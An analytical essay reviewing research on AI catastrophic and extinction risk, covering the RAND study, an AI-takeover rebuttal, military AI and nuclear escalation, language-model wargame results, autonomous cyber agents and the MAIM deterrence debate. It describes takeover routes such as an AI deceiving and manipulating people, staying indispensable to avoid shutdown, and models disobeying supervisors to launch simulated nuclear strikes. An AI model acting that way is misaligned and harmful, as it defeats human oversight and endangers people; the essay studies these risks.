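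Whether the hypothesis survived depends largely on the word "conclusively". The team found no scenario in which AI would definitely cause extinction, but hardly any danger from a machine that doesn't exist yet could meet that standard. They examined the three routes separately but acknowledged that a capable attacker might combine them, so that no single method had to kill everyone. They also noted that a small surviving population might die out in the next natural catastrophe. Both possibilities would make extinction easier to cause than the separate results imply.

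### What an AI would need

From the three scenarios the team derived four requirements, and they concluded that an AI without all four would fail:

- the objective of causing human extinction
- control over key physical systems, such as chemical plants or robots
- the ability to keep running without people to maintain it
- the ability to persuade or deceive people, so that they help it and don't notice what it is doing

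AI's need for maintenance protects people for as long as it depends on them to provide it. If an AI started a pandemic, the staff of power stations and data centres would fall ill with everyone else, and the AI would probably shut down before it reached the last survivors. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps arguments about AI risk, describes a similar optimistic case, in which superintelligence arrives before AI that can sustain itself, so if civilization collapsed, the AI would die out and some humans would survive.

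The requirement of an objective is more controversial. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that catastrophic risk doesn't require an explicit intention to harm and can also come from organisational failure or competition. Part of the disagreement is over scope, since they include irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment, whereas RAND counts only extinction. RAND is surely right that secretly making enough gas to overheat the planet would require intent.

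But an AI could pursue extinction as a means to another goal. The hypothetical paperclip maximizer kills people because they might switch it off and because it can turn their atoms into paperclips. People have also wiped out many species without meaning to. The dodo, for example, died out after sailors and the animals they brought overran its island.

Each of the four requirements can also serve as a warning sign. Objectives are the hardest to check, for the same reason RAND set them aside. Testers can look for deception, and Vermeer notes that developers have already observed AI with a capacity for scheming. Inspectors can see which physical systems an AI controls. Vermeer also recommends better pandemic surveillance and restrictions on the most powerful heat-trapping gases, which would make an attack harder whoever was behind it.

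Robots could meet two requirements at once, by acting in the physical world and by doing the maintenance. In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, published four months after the extinction study, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) warned that a software update might one day be enough to make millions of robots serve an AI-enabled adversary. Their subject is attacks on the United States, not extinction. They recommend making robots specialised rather than generally capable, and banning combinations of abilities that pose excessive risks. They want governments to start building the institutions to manage this risk now, because it will probably be too late once the technology has arrived.

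### Killing everyone at once or after a takeover

A month after the study, the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that tries to inform the public about existential risks, published a reply. It argued that those who seize power seldom kill everyone in the territory they want, but use enough force to make resistance look pointless. It cited the German bombing of Rotterdam in May 1940, which killed about 1,150 of the Netherlands' nine million people, or roughly one in 8,000, before the country surrendered.

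An AI that took control of the world in this way could then kill people by any method and over any length of time. On this view, RAND should have asked whether an AI could take control, rather than whether a nuclear war or a pandemic could kill everyone. Taking control might require far less killing.

The Rotterdam example is slightly oversimplified. The Dutch had already been fighting an invading army for four days, and the Germans were threatening to bomb other cities, so the figure of 1,150 greatly understates the force behind the surrender. The occupation that followed supports the Observatory better. The Germans murdered about three quarters of the Jews in the Netherlands, using registers they had ordered officials to compile. A bombing raid could not have singled people out like that. The occupation ended after five years because armies arrived from abroad, but after a worldwide takeover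 there would be no outside country to send them.

If an AI took control, most of the obstacles that RAND relies on would disappear. A remote island may protect its inhabitants from a pandemic, but not from an AI that has a century to find them. The AI would no longer need to hide its plans. It could keep people alive to run the power stations until robots were ready to replace them, which would put people in roughly the position of Ferguson's horses. It might not even need to aim for extinction, since it could take over the world's farmland for some other purpose and let people die out.

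The reply doesn't show that a takeover is possible, though. The Observatory suggests that an AI could manipulate people's beliefs through the media, steal money from banks and hire people to do physical work, but admits that this is speculation. Two of RAND's requirements also apply, since an AI would have to control physical systems and persuade or deceive many people before it could rule anyone. The Observatory also assumes that an AI would keep control once it had it. No human empire has done so, although an AI could outlive any emperor because software can be copied.

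The Observatory is therefore right that RAND's study does not show humanity would survive a hostile AI. But its reply does not refute RAND's narrower conclusion that it would be extremely hard for an AI to kill everyone in a single campaign using these three means. A later RAND scenario, in which an AI controls robots, drones and the supply of water and power, is closer to what the Observatory wanted.

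The choice between the two questions also affects which precautions look useful. Fewer warheads and better pandemic surveillance would help against a sudden attack, but much less against an AI that had already made itself indispensable to the economy. In that case, the important safeguard is keeping the ability to switch the AI off.

### What the method can rule out

RAND's method works best where physical limits determine the outcome. Even a superintelligence could not make 12,000 warheads cover the whole Earth, so RAND's result for nuclear war holds whether a superintelligence or human error causes the war. But it holds only for arsenals similar to today's. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that the destructive power of the world's explosives grew ten-thousandfold between 1925 and its peak in the 1980s. A catastrophic nuclear winter seems unlikely with present stockpiles,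 but would be much more likely if they were orders of magnitude larger. An AI that greatly accelerated industry could help to build such stockpiles, a possibility that RAND's phrase "existing constraints" allows for.

The method can't rule out ways of causing extinction that nobody has thought of yet. A team that applied it in 1925 might have examined high explosives, poison gas and influenza, and would have missed nuclear weapons. The Observatory objects that RAND gives no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to three known dangers, and questions whether people can predict the plans of something much smarter than they are.

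RAND could fairly answer that nobody can analyse a weapon without knowing what it is, and that no evidence could refute the claim that "it would think of something". That is a good reason to study known dangers first, but not to treat three of them as the full list. *Extinction of the human species*, which reviews a wider range of causes, reaches a similarly guarded conclusion, that extinction may seem unlikely but nobody can rule it out.

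The method is also of little use for studying slow routes to extinction. It is a search for a single campaign that would leave no survivors, which suits what Kasirzadeh calls decisive risk but would miss an accumulation of smaller harms.

### How the study changed in the retelling

Vermeer's essay is more sceptical in tone than the report. According to its subtitle, "a little math" shows extinction wouldn't be that easy, and Vermeer calls pandemics and nuclear war more real and tangible concerns than AI doom. In a version republished by Common Dreams, Vermeer quotes the 2023 statement on extinction and responds, "Okay, guys." In the report, the "actor" who seeks extinction could be a person, a government or a machine. In the essay, it is a "superevil AI", which makes the danger sound more like the science fiction Vermeer mentions in the opening line.

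On engineered disease, however, the essay is more alarming than the report, though the two are compatible. The report leaves open whether the danger is likely, while Vermeer tells magazine readers that the team "did deem pandemics a plausible extinction threat".

Other outlets simplified the study further. The Sociable called it a wargame and referred to its scenarios as simulations, though Vermeer describes three people analysing how an AI might exploit known threats. ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist* summarised the essay under the headline "AI probably won't kill us all" and listed climate change among the unlikely routes to extinction. That is correct for ordinary warming but omits the powerful greenhouse gases, which the report treats as the clearest extinction threat.

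| Route | RAND report | Vermeer's essay | ConsumerAffairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | No plausible way for AI to cause extinction | Some people would most likely survive | Unlikely |
| Engineered disease | Likelihood undetermined, can't be ruled out | Plausible extinction threat | A bigger threat than the other two |
| Climate | True extinction threat, AI's role unclear | Ordinary warming no, much stronger gases yes | Unlikely |

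The word "probably" in that headline also changes the finding. The team studied how difficult it would be for an AI to kill everyone, not how likely that is. Breaking into a bank vault is very hard, but the likelihood of a break-in also depends on how many skilled burglars are trying. Turning RAND's finding into a forecast would require knowing how capable future AI will be and what goals it will have, and the team deliberately left the question of goals out of the study.

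Alarming headlines can be based on equally little. In September 2026, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* reported that AI researchers "shook the world" by acknowledging a non-zero chance that AI would kill off humanity within a decade. RAND's team had already said that it couldn't rule out extinction, although it gave no date.

In the essay, Vermeer also rejects shutting down AI development as a precaution, a position that the three scenarios can't support. Vermeer argues that a shutdown makes sense "only if people don't care much about the benefits of AI". But people can care a great deal about a benefit and still be willing to wait for it, as patients do when regulators spend years testing a new drug. Barnett and Scher, who want a halt, acknowledge that the delay is a drawback. Deciding between their position and Vermeer's would require comparing the benefits of AI with the likelihood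 of catastrophe, and RAND's study estimated neither.

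## Military AI as a global catastrophic risk

A nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people and still fall far short of extinction as RAND defines it. Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023), in *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, consider harm on that scale. They argue that autonomous weapons, the military AI people most often fear, probably couldn't cause a global catastrophe by themselves in the near future. They also argue that military AI could make existing dangers worse, above all nuclear war.

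Maas and colleagues define a global catastrophe as at least a million deaths in several regions of the world, over a period of minutes to several years. They chose a figure between those in an influential earlier definition, which had treated 10,000 deaths as too few and 10 million as enough. Because the deaths must occur in several regions, a dictator who used armed drones to kill two million people in one country wouldn't cause a global catastrophe by this definition, although Maas and colleagues list genocide among the cases that need more research.

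### Could autonomous weapons kill a million people?

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks its targets without a human operator. A 2017 survey found 49 weapon systems in service that could do this. Most of the debate about autonomous weapons has concerned law and human dignity rather than how many people they could kill.

The case for treating small armed drones as weapons of mass destruction rests largely on their low price. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, assumed that each drone might cost $100 and that half of all attacks would succeed. Killing 100,000 people would then take 200,000 drones, or $20 million, which Aguirre doubled to $40 million to cover delivery. At the same rates, killing a million people would take two million drones and cost $400 million, which many governments could afford.

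Maas and colleagues answer that a state with nuclear weapons would gain little from such a swarm. A Minuteman III missile with three warheads costs an estimated $48.5 million and could kill far more than 100,000 people. Supply also looked like a serious obstacle, since a 2019 forecast projected worldwide purchases of only about 2,000 military attack drones over the following decade. They conclude that swarms could in principle cause mass casualties in cities but are unlikely to reach the threshold for a global catastrophe unless political, economic or technological conditions change.

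Some of those conditions have changed. The war in Ukraine has turned small attack drones into a mass-produced weapon, so the 2019 forecast is now a poor guide. Even in 2020, people bought about five million consumer drones, more than twice the number in the calculation above. The verdict now depends more on delivery, which Maas and colleagues mention only in passing. It still seems very hard to bring two million short-range drones close to their victims in several parts of the world before the defenders notice and start shooting them down.

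### From nuclear command to nuclear war

Nuclear weapons could already cause a global catastrophe. A US war plan of 1962 would have killed an estimated 285 million people in the target countries alone. Some climate scientists think that smoke from 100 nuclear bombs dropped on cities could ruin enough harvests to put two billion people at risk of starvation, though others dispute their models. A military AI system could therefore contribute to a catastrophe without killing anyone itself, by making a government more likely to use its nuclear weapons.

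The most obvious fear is that a machine could launch nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union built a system close to this, called Perimeter. Once switched on in a crisis, it could launch the arsenal with very few people involved if its sensors detected a nuclear attack and it lost contact with the Kremlin. Few states seem to want such a system today. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*.

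That promise covers the final decision, but leaders base that decision on information from radars, satellites and analysts. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe a Pentagon strategy called Joint All-Domain Command and Control, which would use AI to organise and analyse incoming information so that commanders can act faster. One of the strategy's five lines of work brings in nuclear command and communications. This doesn't let AI make nuclear decisions, but it could give an AI system's conclusions to the people who do.

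AI can shorten the time for that decision by making attacks faster or by making officers believe that the enemy will act faster. Maas and colleagues stress that the belief alone could be enough. A government that thinks its rival's computers can plan a strike in seconds may feel unable to wait for a second report, even if the rival has no such computers.

*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) reports that American early-warning systems produced 1,152 moderately serious false alarms between 1977 and 1984, nearly three a week. People had to assess each one before they could rule it out. AI might do this better than people, but with 144 alarms a year, even a system that judged them correctly 99.9% of the time would mistake a false alarm for an attack about once every seven years. Because real nuclear attacks are so rare, almost every attack it reported would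 be false.

An officer who understood this would distrust the machine's warning, but one with the same automation bias as the air-defence officers in the earlier example might accept it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) lists this bias among the main dangers even if AI turns out to be a fairly normal technology. It recommends independent review of systems close to nuclear weapons, and tests of how people actually behave when using those systems.

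The danger that Zwetsloot and Dafoe described is different, because a state can fear for the survival of its own forces even when every machine works. Maas and colleagues add that cheap autonomous drones could follow nuclear-armed submarines for long periods. Even a drone that only watched a submarine might look like a scout for a first strike.

These routes lead to different kinds of war. A government that thought it had located all its enemy's submarines might attack deliberately, whereas one that believed a false alarm would attack by mistake. In what Maas and colleagues call catalytic escalation, a third party provokes two nuclear powers into fighting, for instance with a cyberattack that the victim blames on the wrong country. A human could give the order in all these cases. Keeping humans in charge of launches guards against a machine like Perimeter, but it offers much less protection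 when a president has bad information and four minutes to decide.

### Could AI steady a crisis?

The same technology could also give leaders more time, because better sensors and faster analysis might expose a false alarm sooner. Kempkey and colleagues mainly argue that AI makes smaller wars more dangerous, but they concede that it may aid crisis management as much as it harms it. They mention better early warning and communication, as well as technical standards that record where an image came from, which could help a government recognise a faked video of an attack.

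AI may also favour the defender. In Ukraine, cheap drones and constant surveillance have led to severe losses in massed armoured assaults. If attackers expect heavier losses, states have less reason to strike first and less reason to fear that others will. The political scientist Paul Scharre doubts that there is an AI arms race, because military spending on AI is growing far more slowly than the abnormal rate that marks one. Arms races also don't reliably lead to war.

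The argument from Ukraine is stronger for land wars than for nuclear deterrence. It is reassuring if tanks can't advance, but that doesn't show whether submarines can stay hidden. The sensors that assure one government it isn't under attack may also locate its rival's missiles. Whether AI steadies a crisis probably depends on which uses armed forces adopt first and whether both sides have them.

### Language models as leaders in simulated crises

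Because researchers cannot stage a real nuclear crisis, they have language models play the leaders in simulated ones. In a 2024 study, Rivera and colleagues had five models act as decision-makers for invented countries. The models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2, are now several generations old. Their choices ranged from trade agreements to nuclear attack, and another model described the consequences. Fujimoto and Benz summarise the results by saying that all five models tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly. Peaceful actions were still more common, and violent or nuclear ones were rare.

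Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, used newer models and a more elaborate game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played in pairs as the leaders of two nuclear-armed rivals loosely based on the Cold War superpowers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation and predicted the other's next move. Each then announced an action and privately chose what to do, which could differ from what it had announced.

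The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a choice with a more aggressive one to imitate an accident or an unauthorised act, and only the side responsible knew that it was unintended. The table shows the share of games in which each model reached each of four levels of escalation.

| Model | Nuclear signalling, such as alerts | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic nuclear attack | All-out nuclear war |
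|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Both sides engaged in nuclear signalling in 95% of the games, a figure that is easy to mistake for the rate of nuclear use. All-out war was much rarer, and only Gemini chose it. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because a simulated accident turned a lesser nuclear option into total war. The figures for tactical use may be too high, because Payne's scale ranks a threat of strategic attack above a tactical strike. A model that only made the threat therefore seems to count as having passed the tactical level.

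No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved some concession, even when it was losing, and this is harder to explain by the scoring. Deadlines also made a large difference. GPT-5.2 escalated beyond the tactical level in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so something else in those scenarios may have contributed. A game that stops at a fixed turn also gives the loser little reason for restraint, because the players don't face the consequences afterwards.

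Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, used simpler questions and collected far more answers. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, half of them about escalation. Eight models each answered every version of every scenario five times by choosing from a fixed list of responses, producing about 380,000 answers in total. In the escalation scenarios, each model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers and to threaten their use in 8% to 22%.

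GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, so its very different results must come mostly from how the studies were set up. Payne counted a whole game if a model crossed a threshold even once over many turns, while Jensen and colleagues counted single answers. Payne's models also faced an opponent who kept escalating. It isn't clear that GPT-5.2 has a single rate of recommending nuclear war, and neither figure measures one.

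The models' answers varied even when only the order of the options changed. The answers from all five runs matched for only 43% of the escalation prompts, and for 24% a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The answers also varied with the country the model advised. Averaged across the models, 31% of answers were nuclear threats or nuclear use for North Korea, compared with 10% for the United States. Jensen and colleagues don't call this bias, because real states have different nuclear doctrines.

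*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes a game in which only one side has nuclear weapons and a launch brings certain victory without retaliation. Nine models played the last round, in which only the language varied. Some recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English, though it is hard to think of a good reason why the language of the question should matter.

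For a government, this instability may be a bigger problem than the average level of aggression. A minister who asks an AI adviser a question once gets a confident answer and cannot know that asking again would have produced a different one.

These experiments are much weaker evidence of what governments would do. No human leaders played Payne's game or answered Jensen and colleagues' questions, so nobody knows whether people would have been more restrained. A 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, but that game had no nuclear options.

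Real advisers can also suggest options that aren't on the list. When Jensen and colleagues let models reject all the options, the models did so in 19% of escalation answers, though their alternatives mostly combined existing options or attached conditions to them. Several models refuse to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, so the study of Japanese presented the decision as a move in an academic game. Even if the results show only how models play games, they are still some reason for concern, because Mythos 5 attacked real people while reasoning that they were part of an exercise.

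Most of these simulations test the judgement of a model that has been given authority, so they are more relevant to bad advice than to loss of control. An exception is a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues, also summarised by Fujimoto and Benz, in which models disobeyed their supervisor's commands and launched simulated nuclear strikes.

### Cyber weapons that act on their own

Promises about nuclear launches don't cover other weapons. In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, Dubber and Lazar (2025) worry about military AI agents that plan and carry out cyberattacks with no human involved. They argue that AI safety researchers and military ethicists, the two groups best placed to see this danger, both missed it. In their view, safety researchers describe loss of control vaguely and tie it to a superintelligence that doesn't exist yet, while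 military ethicists concentrate on killer robots and who is responsible when a machine kills someone.

Dubber and Lazar argue that both groups overlooked how software differs from a robot. They compare a robot tank that escapes control to an industrial accident, because it soon runs out of fuel and ammunition. Software needs neither, and it can copy itself. They also think states have strong reasons to aim software agents at electricity, water and fuel supplies, since the threat would give a weak country leverage over a strong one. Some governments might want an agent that would retaliate automatically after an enemy had destroyed them, much as Perimeter would have done with missiles. Rivalry would push them to deploy it before testing it properly.

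One objection is that AI agents are too unreliable to work without supervision. Dubber and Lazar reply that computer networks are more orderly than battlefields, and that two much simpler programs, the WannaCry and NotPetya worms of 2017, did more than $14 billion of damage. Crude software can therefore do great economic harm, but the worms caused far fewer than a million deaths. Dubber and Lazar also set a lower bar for catastrophe than Maas and colleagues, placing the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, which killed roughly 230,000 people, at the lower end of their scale. Weeks without power or clean water might kill that many people in a large country, but Dubber and Lazar don't estimate how many deaths an agent could cause.

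Dubber and Lazar's charge of neglect is somewhat too strong. They acknowledge that safety researchers had named cyberattacks as a tool a rogue AI might use, and Maas and colleagues had already discussed AI-assisted cyberattacks on nuclear command. But Dubber and Lazar were right that this danger could arise before superintelligence. A year later, agents that were not superintelligent attacked real organisations during two hacking tests.

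Dubber and Lazar don't expect a ban to work, because cyber weapons are cheap, easy to deny and difficult to inspect. They would rather have governments keep such agents from proxy groups and develop defences against them. They also want operators to be able to run power and water systems by hand. Manual control seems worthwhile even if their forecast is wrong, since it would also help against ordinary hackers.

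### Smaller wars and the loss of control

Research on AI and war mostly concerns great powers such as the United States and China. Kempkey and colleagues question the assumption that civil wars, proxy wars and other smaller conflicts matter much less. There were 61 active conflicts involving states in 2024, the most since records began in 1946. To explain how one of them could grow into a war between great powers, they multiply four factors:

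risk = rate of smaller wars × share that draw in great powers on opposing sides × share of those that escalate × (1 − share that diplomacy defuses)

They don't put numbers into the formula, but an invented example shows how it works. Suppose ten wars in a decade could plausibly attract great powers, 30% do, 20% of those begin to escalate, and diplomacy defuses 95% of the escalating ones. The result is 10 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.05, or 0.03 great-power wars per decade. If diplomacy's success rate slips from 95% to 90%, the risk doubles. (Strictly, the product is an expected number of wars, not the probability that Kempkey and colleagues call it, since its first factor is a rate.)

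AI could affect the risk of escalation through proxy wars in several ways. Cheap drones make it easier for a great power to join a war and deny it. An autonomous weapon might hit a great power's forces by mistake, and faked videos could make it harder for diplomats to establish what happened. But deniability can also restrain a conflict, because a government that hasn't admitted to fighting finds it easier to stop. Kempkey and colleagues judge it somewhat likely that AI will increase the risk of escalation, and say the increase may be small.

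The Cold War is the main evidence against Kempkey and colleagues, because none of its dozens of proxy wars led to direct war between the superpowers. They argue that the risk was high but managed well, thanks to established channels between the two capitals and hours rather than seconds to decide. The record is compatible with that explanation. If there had been 40 such wars, each with a 5% chance of escalating, the chance that none would escalate would still have been about 13%. But a much lower risk would explain the record more easily. It is also debatable whether none escalated, since Chinese and American troops fought each other in Korea.

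Kempkey and colleagues then describe three routes from smaller wars to loss of control over AI, which they call the most speculative part of their study. One is that pressure may lead a losing army to deploy an AI system before anyone has checked whether it does what its developers intended. But a failure in battle is so dangerous that commanders may prefer tools they already trust.

War could also increase the risk from AI by giving it wider access. A government short of officials after years of fighting might let AI systems handle intelligence, supplies and even commands. A misaligned system would then have more information and be able to do more, with fewer people checking its work. But AI could also reduce this risk if it kept better records and helped the remaining officials supervise more.

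Both of these routes also apply to great powers, which will probably have more capable systems, and Kempkey and colleagues aren't sure that smaller wars add much to the pressure that competition already creates. All three routes assume that the armies and militias in these wars can get very advanced AI.

The route through detection applies more to smaller wars. Outsiders may not see what an AI system is doing in a conflict zone, or may be unable to tell its actions from those of an enemy. Satellite images and other public evidence could help them do so, but someone must still be able to intervene. AISI could stop its agents quickly because they were running on its own systems, but in a civil war with several armies and foreign backers, no one may have both the authority and the safe access to switch a system off.

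## A deterrence proposal for superintelligence and political scientists' replies

When two great powers compete over AI, each has a strong motive to disable the other's most dangerous systems. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed using that motive to protect against catastrophe. Hendrycks is an AI researcher who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then running Scale AI. They took their main idea from nuclear strategy and called it mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. Political scientists at RAND who study war replied the same month.

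### How the threat of sabotage is meant to work

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a state with sole control of superintelligence might invent weapons faster than other countries could respond to them. They compare its position to that of the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, add that such a state might even be able to destroy its rivals without fear of nuclear retaliation. A promise to use the technology peacefully would do little to reassure those rivals, since Russia, for example, would hardly believe such a promise from the United States.

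Rivals would therefore try to stop the project before it succeeded. They could start by secretly sabotaging a model's training, then move on to open cyberattacks and finally to missiles. Hendrycks and Khoja think such attacks would work because the data centres are too large and hot to bury easily and most AI companies have weak security. A government that expects such attacks to stop its project has less reason to start it.

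They most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely by themselves. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has talked about doing a decade's research in a year. If a country with a six-month lead managed that while its rival continued at the old pace, its lead would grow to nine and a half years within twelve months.

People would supervise very little of this research, so a recursion is also a likely way to lose control of a superintelligence. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang use this risk to connect loss of control with war between great powers. Rivals may be conquered if the leading state keeps control, and they face the superintelligence itself if it loses control. They have a reason to stop the project either way, so even a government that considers rogue AI a fantasy could support the policy.

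Deterrence through sabotage works less well against terrorism. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang worry that AI will give small groups abilities that only great powers used to have, such as making biological weapons. A group with no data centre has little to fear from sabotage, so the three authors rely on nonproliferation, keeping advanced chips and the most dangerous AI capabilities away from such groups. Sabotage also offers little protection against passive loss of control, because a society that gradually hands over its decisions to AI has no single project for a rival to attack.

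The proposal also uses "existential" in a narrower sense than Ord does. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a commentary by Jason Ross Arnold, explains that in national security an existential threat can be a threat to a country's power and need not endanger humanity. In this sense, the Chinese government would suffer an existential defeat if it lost its place as a great power.

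### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

Under mutual assured destruction (MAD), each nuclear power can destroy the other even after suffering a surprise attack, so neither gains by attacking first. MAIM differs from MAD in almost every respect.

| Question | Mutual assured destruction | Mutual assured AI malfunction |
|---|---|---|
| What does each side threaten? | To destroy the other country | To disable the other's AI project |
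| When would it act? | After a nuclear attack | Before the project succeeds |
| What can each side see? | Missile silos, bombers and launches | Chips and data centres, but rarely new algorithms |
| What crosses the line? | A nuclear attack | An intelligence recursion, or another step that rivals define |
| Does the threat survive a first strike? | Yes, if enough weapons do | It isn't meant to need to, but a finished superintelligence might block it |

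MAIM is a weaker deterrent because its punishment is much milder. The RAND researchers, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, objected that a state that gives up its project bears "essentially the same costs as being the victim of a MAIM attack". In a made-up example, a superintelligence project is worth 100 points if it succeeds and nothing if it fails, and rivals stop 90% of such projects. Trying is worth 10 points on average and giving up is worth 0, so the state should try. Only some further downside, such as the risk that sabotage leads to war, can deter it, so a greater risk of war makes the deterrent stronger.

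Hendrycks and Khoja offer a partial answer, in which rivals would threaten only especially risky methods, such as a recursion, and leave a state free to develop AI more cautiously. If the cautious programme is worth 30 points, the state should choose it over the gamble worth 10. This works only if rivals can tell a cautious programme from a reckless one.

Michael Mazarr, one of the RAND researchers, is most concerned with the last row of the table. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he argues that MAIM reverses the logic that kept the nuclear peace. MAD was stable because a first strike was futile, whereas MAIM makes first strikes the normal way to enforce the rules. These strikes may also be possible only for a time, because a state that reached superintelligence before it was attacked could perhaps block them. That gives the state a reason to hurry and its rivals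 a reason to strike early.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM is a form of preemption. They say it doesn't depend on retaliation, or even on the victim finding out who was responsible, and that critics shouldn't judge it by the assumptions of MAD. That is reasonable, but it means the long nuclear peace isn't evidence that MAIM would work. They instead compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with, while the United States and China both have them.

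### Would anyone carry out the threat?

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, made three main objections to MAIM: the threat isn't credible, there is no clear threshold for acting on it, and it invites preventive war.

Mazarr questions the credibility of the deterrent threat, arguing that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the supply chains for the best AI chips are so fragile that a powerful state could block them for months or years. Both claims could be true, since a few well-chosen attacks might delay a project without ending it. But the attacker would then have to strike again, and the victim would have learned from the first attack. The sceptics also have some historical support, since the United States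 didn't attack the Soviet nuclear programme even while it alone had the atomic bomb.

Covert sabotage is easier to imagine than bombing, but *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that AI could improve surveillance and security until such sabotage and cyberattacks no longer worked. MAIM would then depend on missiles alone and be dangerously unstable.

Threatening to retaliate in kind might not prevent sabotage either. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller, another of the RAND researchers, compares the loser of an AI race to a chess player who is happy to give up a rook for a queen. A country that is behind might accept the destruction of its own AI industry if it could destroy the leader's.

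The objection about thresholds is harder to answer. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge from "a thousand incremental steps", at different times in different fields, so no single step would obviously justify an attack. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* also holds that there is no discrete threshold, and that the gap between American and Chinese capabilities matters instead. On that view, a country a week behind has little to fear, and the gap can widen slowly without any dramatic action.

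Hendrycks and Khoja answer that an intelligence recursion is a usable threshold, and that deterrence doesn't require a precise one anyway. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could lead to a nuclear response. They haven't said how destructive it would have to be, and no one has tested the limit. But everyone would notice if the American power grid failed, whereas a recursion would happen inside a data centre that might look no different from outside. A company could also evade the word "autonomous" by having one engineer approve each experiment, just as the air-defence officers in the earlier example approved every recommendation.

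The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM*, by David Abecassis, treats a clearly communicated red line and a credible threat as basic conditions of deterrence. He argues that a recursion might take only days or weeks, leaving rivals too little time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put it at months to years.

The objection about preventive war follows from the other two. If nobody knows when the dangerous moment has come, each side has to watch the other constantly and may attack too soon. Rehman and colleagues warned of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the race to superintelligence creates this danger with or without MAIM. They suggest that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their best models. MAIM is supposed to make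 such a war less likely by adding graduated sabotage, talks about red lines, and inspections.

Hendrycks and Khoja are right that refusing to adopt MAIM wouldn't make the fear go away. But they also expect international norms to become more accepting of sabotage, which would make it easier for governments to justify mistaken attacks as well as necessary ones. The talks and inspections are what would calm the situation, and governments could pursue those without threatening to attack anybody.

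### Would superintelligence cancel nuclear deterrence?

All of this assumes that a lead in AI could become overwhelming. James Fearon, a political scientist who contributed another chapter to the book by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that it could. He expects nuclear powers to remain able to destroy some of an attacker's cities, which would make them dangerous to invade however good the attacker's drones are.

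To disarm a nuclear power, an attacker would need an enormous number of things to go right at once, in an operation it couldn't rehearse. More intelligence wouldn't supply missing information. For example, if a general chose between plans by tossing a coin in a closed room, even a superintelligence couldn't know the result before the order went out. Defenders could also disconnect their command systems from outside networks. If missile defence became nearly perfect, they could smuggle small nuclear devices into the attacker's country, as traffickers do with drugs.

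Fearon rightly points out that no policy can be shown to work if we can imagine a superintelligence having any ability at all. But one of the suggested answers, hiding nuclear devices in foreign cities, might preserve deterrence while creating new chances for theft, accidents and false alarms. Fearon concedes that efforts to restore deterrence could be dangerous, and thinks AI is more likely to threaten security by helping terrorists obtain weapons of mass destruction and by spreading distrust.

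If Fearon is right, a government has much less reason to sabotage its rival, but this will affect its decision only if it accepts Fearon's argument. Mueller argues in the same book that stability depends on what leaders expect from advanced AI, whether or not those expectations are correct. A mistaken belief that a rival is about to escape nuclear deterrence could therefore be enough to start a war. Mueller advises the leading country not to exaggerate the military potential of its AI, but adds that companies trying to attract investment have a strong incentive to exaggerate it.

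### What intelligence agencies can see

Arnold, writing in a magazine that Hendrycks edits, focuses on how hard it is to observe a rival's progress. Chips and data centres are fairly easy to count, but progress also depends on algorithms, model design and efficient use of data. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which cost considerably less to develop than leading American models, and senior US officials said it had surprised them.

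Observation is harder still because progress may come in sudden bursts and in many laboratories at once. At least a dozen laboratories are working on frontier models in the United States alone. Spying can also cause trouble, because an agent who can measure a rival's progress can probably steal its secrets too, and a country that discovers the agent can't easily tell which was the purpose.

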